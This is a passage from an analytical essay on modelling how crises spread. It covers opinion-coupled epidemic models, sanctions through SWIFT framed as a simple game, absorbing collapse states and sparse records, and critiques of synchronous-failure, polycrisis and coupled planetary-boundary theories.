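In these equations, β already includes the number of contacts, and tanh keeps the opinion between −1 and 1. The background sense of urgency is u, the strength of the reaction to infection is g, and peer pressure is h. If u + gx + ho² is below 1, the opinion returns to neutral. If it is above 1, a slight leaning in either direction grows.

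One set of values from their simulations has β = 0.75, δ = 0.3, u = 0.7, g = 0.7 and h = 0.3. The plain SIS model then settles at 60 percent infected. The new equations instead have two stable levels, 43 percent if the population began with a slight leaning towards caution and 78 percent if it leaned the other way. A small difference in first reactions could therefore lead to very different epidemics in two countries with the same disease and the same rates.

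With stronger peer pressure and urgency, a population that starts out cautious eliminates the infection. For the values used in the simulation, contact falls to about 27 percent of normal, which lowers the reproduction number from 2.5 to 0.7. Peer pressure then keeps contact at that level indefinitely, even though nobody is ill any more.

### When caution does the damage

Neither paper models any harm from avoiding contact. That is a reasonable simplification for wearing a mask, but a country that permanently traded at 27 percent of its normal level would suffer badly. In an economy, avoidance can also spread the crisis, as when worried banks call in their loans.

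Adding the harm from lost trade to the trading example can reverse the result. Suppose a healthy country that lost all its trade would fall into recession at a rate of 0.1 a month, and one that lost part of its trade would do so at a proportionally lower rate. The steady share of countries in recession then rises from 29 percent to 50 percent, the same as without caution. If the rate is 0.2, the share is 63 percent, and the countries would have been better off ignoring the danger. So before applying a model of cautious behaviour to banks or trade, a researcher has to find out whether withdrawing protects the system or harms it.

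The populations in both papers also respond only to infections that have already happened, so the models can't produce a bank run that starts when every bank is solvent but depositors expect one another to withdraw. Bizyaeva and colleagues cite other work that combines epidemics with game theory, where people weigh the risk against the burden of protecting themselves. Depositors make the same kind of decision. Neither paper compares its model with a real epidemic, and Ordorica Arango and colleagues left this for later work.

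### Links cut on purpose

A government may cut a link to protect itself or, when it imposes sanctions, to hurt someone else. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some governments can use links to hurt others far more effectively than other governments can. Businesses tend to route their payments, data and goods through a few central hubs because it is efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*) or deny others access to it (the *chokepoint effect*). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

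Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions were sending more than 6.5 billion messages a year. Nineteen Iranian banks used it in 2010. In early 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions against SWIFT if it kept serving Iran. The European Union also banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected them. Restoring access became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

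A fixed spreading rate describes these events poorly. In an SIS model, a node harms its neighbours only while it is infected, but the United States and the European Union were functioning normally when they cut Iran off. They also chose the link deliberately. Motter and Lai's simulated attacks on the busiest nodes of a power grid come closer, but their model leaves out what an attacker wants from the grid and how the attacker expects it to respond.

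A game-theoretic model starts with what each side wants and what it expects the other to do. Suppose state A controls a payments hub and demands that state B give up a weapons programme. (The costs and gains are invented.)

- Giving up the programme costs B 6 and gains A 4.
- If B refuses, A can cut it off, which costs A 2 in lost business, or back down, which costs A 3 in lost credibility. A therefore carries out its threat.
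- Being cut off costs B 10 if it depends on the hub, but only 5 if it has another way to make payments.

A dependent state gives in because 6 is less than 10, and a prepared state refuses. If A can't tell which kind it faces, threats benefit A on average only when more than a third of possible targets are dependent.

| Share of targets that depend on the hub | Does A make threats? | Disputes that end in a cut-off |
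|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 0% |
| 80% | Yes | 20% |
| 50% | Yes | 50% |
| 20% | No | 0% |

Cut-offs never happen when the hub is at its most powerful, because every target gives in, or when the hub is nearly useless. A researcher who counted cut-offs while 80 percent of targets were dependent would estimate a rate of 20 percent. As more states built alternatives, the true rate would first rise well above 20 percent and then drop to zero.

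The possibility of retaliation can also change the outcome even if nobody retaliates. If B could answer a cut-off by banning exports of a mineral that A needs, A would lose a further 2. Carrying out the threat would then lose A 4, while backing down would lose it only 3. B would know that A was bluffing, so A would gain nothing by threatening. The historical record would show neither a sanction nor an export ban, although the possibility of both had determined the outcome.

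The game gives exact answers only because its losses are invented. Real governments hide how much a sanction would hurt them, and a researcher who can choose the losses freely can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Farrell and Newman don't use a formal game, and they acknowledge that their argument doesn't predict exactly how rivals will respond.

Their evidence is mixed on who can use the hub. They suggest that the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition in 2012, because SWIFT is in Europe. When the United States threatened new sanctions in 2018, the European Union objected, but SWIFT still removed important Iranian institutions, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. The threat of American penalties seems to have mattered more than the location of SWIFT's headquarters.

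There is stronger evidence that targets change the network in response. After the United States barred the Chinese company ZTE from buying American parts, China's government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Western threats to remove Russia from SWIFT after the 2014 crisis in Ukraine encouraged Russia to look for other ways to pay. German politicians began to discuss a separate European payments channel after the American move against Iran. Farrell and Newman expect American power to suffer more if allies defect than if rivals do, because European states control important hubs of their own or could build them.

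Bartha (2026) points out in *Hosting is not capturing* that building alternatives is expensive and that the state controlling a hub has strong reason to obstruct it. Some governments accept new dependence because they hope to gain from it. Hungary attracted a €7.3 billion battery factory from the Chinese company CATL and supported it with about €800 million in grants, tax relief and infrastructure. Bartha found that up to 2024 the country's battery industry had grown enormously but stayed in the least valuable stage of production. A modeller using a spreading model would take the link between Hungary and China as given, but would need to know what each government expects from the link to predict whether it will last.

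### States with no way back

Some losses are permanent, like the extinction of a species, whereas sanctions can be lifted and most recessions end. In probability theory, a state that a process can never leave is called an *absorbing state*. The plain SIS model has a harmless one, the network with no infected nodes, but a model of societies may also need a harmful one to represent such losses.

Adding an absorbing state to a model makes long-run averages useless, however unlikely the system is to enter that state. The time it takes to get there is a more useful measure. In the recession example without contagion, countries spent 4.8 percent of the time in recession. Now suppose that one recession in 200 ends in permanent collapse. Recessions begin about every 210 months, so a country lasts about 3,500 years on average. Every country eventually collapses, and the 4.8 percent describes only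 the period before that.

Contagion can make a country's collapse come much sooner, even if collapses themselves never spread. With β = 0.02, each country enters a new recession about every 19 months. If one in 200 still ends in collapse, the average wait for a country to collapse falls to about 320 years, ignoring any effect of a collapsed country on the others. Spreading models are therefore relevant to permanent losses, but only if someone can estimate how often a recoverable crisis becomes unrecoverable.

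The global risk network can't provide that estimate. Researchers fitted it first to 13 years of data and later to 17, and no global collapse occurred in either period. If collapses happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of going T years without one is e^(−T/τ), where τ is the average number of years between collapses.

| Average time between collapses | Chance of none in 13 years | Chance of none in 17 years |
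|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7% | 3% |
| 100 years | 88% | 84% |
| 1,000 years | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 10,000 years | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The record is good evidence against a collapse every five years, but almost no evidence about much rarer ones. Someone who initially thought average intervals of 100 and 10,000 years were equally likely should give the longer one a probability of 53 percent after 13 years without a collapse, and 54 percent after 17. Ruling out an average of one collapse a century with 95 percent confidence would take 300 years without one. Maximum likelihood estimation does not help, because it gives a rate of zero for anything that has never happened.

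Even these small changes may be too large. If a collapse would also have ended the research, researchers can only study records without collapses, whatever the true rate of collapse.

Engineers partly solve this problem for blackouts by using the frequency of small ones to estimate how often large ones occur. This requires records of size, which CARP's on-off data don't include. It also assumes that the same pattern holds for crises larger than any on record, which is doubtful if a large enough crisis destroys the means of recovery.

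Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues give a reason why it might in *Synchronous failure* (2015). In the past, they argue, a society in crisis could usually draw money, goods and knowledge from unaffected societies. As the world economy becomes more tightly connected, a major crisis is more likely to affect everyone at once, so fewer outsiders are left to help.

A small change to the SIS model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a country can recover only with help, so that its recovery rate is 0.1 times the share of countries not in recession. With β = 0.02 and ten partners each, the equation becomes

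dx/dt = 0.2x(1 − x) − 0.1x(1 − x) = 0.1x(1 − x)

The share in recession now rises to 100 percent and stays there, because no country is left to help. With the ordinary recovery rate, it stopped at 50 percent. If countries can recover at half that rate without help, it stops at 67 percent. Connections between countries can therefore create an absorbing state, even when any one country could have recovered with the others' support. Helbing's common budget for recoveries has a similar effect.

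### Slow stresses and sudden crises

Homer-Dixon and colleagues think that the spread of a crisis is the last stage of a longer process. First, stresses build up slowly inside separate systems, such as energy and finance. When the stress in a system exceeds its ability to cope, a small trigger can cause a sudden crisis. Several such crises then combine and spread through the networks that connect the systems. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call this process *synchronous failure* and attribute it to three long-term trends: an economy growing relative to the natural resources it uses, denser and faster connections, and institutions and technologies becoming more alike.

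If they are right, a quiet period may be a sign of growing danger. Suppose a system can cope with a stress of up to 100, and the stress starts at 60 and rises by 2 a year. Nothing happens for 20 years, and then the system fails. A model with a constant failure rate, fitted to the first 13 years, would put the risk at zero.

Stresses that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose a food crisis requires both a poor harvest and low grain stocks, and each occurs independently in one year in ten. They coincide once a century on average, so a 13-year record has an 88 percent chance of containing no year with both. A spreading model that adds up the effects of active neighbours, fitted to such a record, would assign no effect to either stress and would predict no crisis when both occur.

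The 2008 food crisis resembles this example. According to Homer-Dixon and colleagues, low stocks from 2007 made the world's food supply unusually sensitive to shocks such as a long drought in Australia. Higher oil prices had raised the cost of farming and encouraged farmers to grow crops for fuel. When Brazil, India, Vietnam and others banned exports, prices rose further, and riots broke out in dozens of poor countries. The food system recovered, with farmers in the main exporting countries growing 25 to 30 percent more wheat and maize the following year.

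Homer-Dixon and colleagues also connect the 2008 financial crisis to oil, which rose from $90 a barrel in January to nearly $150 by June. In their account, many American homeowners in distant suburbs had precarious finances and long drives to work, and more of them defaulted on their mortgages when petrol passed $4 a gallon. But house prices had been falling since 2006, so $4 petrol can't have started the decline. They cite evidence that in several American cities, house prices in 2007 were more likely to fall in areas with long commutes. Fuel costs could explain this, but so could stricter lending, if buyers in those areas were the least able to pay. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis.

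Both cases come from a year in which several crises coincided, which weakens the evidence. A fair test would also include years when several stresses were high but no crisis followed. Homer-Dixon and colleagues propose listing the past century's crises to look for trends, and they define a crisis clearly enough for other researchers to try. But their definition counts only events that did serious harm, so it excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis. A study of permanent losses would need such near misses, because they are some of the best evidence about disasters that have never happened.

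They also respond to the objection that crises often lead to innovation and that science has made societies better at solving problems. They describe a race between worsening problems and people's ability to deal with them, and say that nobody can be sure of the result. This is a sensible answer, but it means that neither a disaster nor a recovery would count against the theory. To make it testable, someone would have to measure stress and coping capacity separately, before a crisis, and state the ratio at which the system should fail.

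### Polycrisis and catastrophe

Some of the same authors later developed the idea into a theory of *polycrisis*, a popular word for several global crises at once. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) keeps the distinction between slow stresses and fast triggers, and describes three ways crises in different systems become connected. The systems may share a stress, a crisis in one may set off a crisis in another, or crises may reinforce each other through feedback.

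The best argument for this approach is that it can include both contagion and a common cause. Climate change may strain both food supplies and governments, a food shortage may then bring down a weak government, and the resulting disorder may reduce the next harvest. A spreading model that leaves out the shared stress, as the global risk network does, would also count the effect of that stress as contagion.

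But the theory doesn't specify how strong any of these effects are. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) teaches analysts to draw diagrams of dominoes and feedback loops. An analyst can draw a plausible arrow between almost any two crises, and a diagram without rates can't show whether an arrow accounts for 1 percent of the damage or 90 percent. In this respect the theory offers less than CARP, whose estimates are at least precise enough to be shown wrong.

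One part of the theory could be quantified. Bartha summarises a polycrisis as a situation in which the combined harm is greater than the sum of its parts. If a pandemic alone would cost a country 5 percent of its income, a war alone would cost 3 percent, and both together cost 10 percent, the interaction accounts for 2 points. But nobody observes the same country with only the pandemic or only the war, so researchers would have to estimate those losses from other countries. An error of a point or two in each could eliminate the estimated interaction.

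Researchers have traditionally studied *global catastrophic risk*, the risk of events that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently damage civilisation, one hazard at a time, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Those who take a systemic approach examine how ordinary weaknesses in food supply, finance and government would make a hazard more deadly. Homer-Dixon and colleagues credit three well-known researchers of global catastrophic risk, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg, with substantive contributions to their paper.

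Suppose a volcanic eruption large enough to ruin harvests worldwide has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in normal times and a 20 percent chance if the world is already in a severe food and trade crisis. If such crises are under way 10 percent of the time, the overall chance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.9 percent. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the 10 percent of the time when the world is already in crisis. A spreading model might estimate how often the world is in such a crisis, but it can't provide the 1 percent or 20 percent figures, on which the result depends just as much.

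Nobody can measure those two probabilities directly either, so the systemic approach has no more evidence about the catastrophe itself. But it can divide the problem into parts researchers can check, such as how many months of grain countries have stored and how quickly farmers could switch crops. The answers would help a government even if the overall probability remained a guess.

### A matrix of crises

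Bertolami and Elísio (2025), in *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries*, went further than the polycrisis theorists and wrote down equations. The *planetary boundaries* are nine measures of how far people have changed the Earth, including its climate, and the limits considered safe for each. Bertolami and Elísio added nine kinds of sociopolitical event, including unemployment, pandemics, poverty and famine, and "bellicose actions", and connected the two sets with a matrix R. In the simplest version,

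d²Eᵢ/dt² = −Σ Rᵢⱼhⱼ

d²hᵢ/dt² = −Σ RⱼᵢEⱼ

where Eᵢ is the strength of an event and hᵢ is the change in a boundary measure since before the industrial era. Each side therefore accelerates or slows the other.

This model improves on an on-off network because it represents the size of crises, the gradual buildup of environmental damage, and the effects that societies and nature have on each other. Bertolami and Elísio showed that if a crisis grows exponentially, environmental damage does too.

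That result follows from the equations for almost any choice of numbers. With one event, one boundary and R = −1, each accelerates the other and both grow exponentially. With R = 1, the difference between them grows exponentially, so one rises and the other falls without limit. The equations contain no recovery that would slow a crisis down, so the model assumes that nothing recovers by itself. The SIS model makes the opposite assumption, that every infected node can recover, and neither assumption is a finding about the world.

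The definitions are also too broad. Any event that is increasing counts as a crisis, including economic growth, and two crises at once count as a polycrisis. If each of the nine events were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the world would be in a polycrisis 98 percent of the time.

Bertolami and Elísio set the initial strengths on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 5 and chose a range of −1 to 1 for the matrix entries. To predict anything, they would need to estimate 81 entries from data. Each entry is the size of one thing's effect on another. To establish an effect of that kind, the study of Japanese supply chains after the 2011 earthquake needed a natural disaster and detailed records of thousands of firms.
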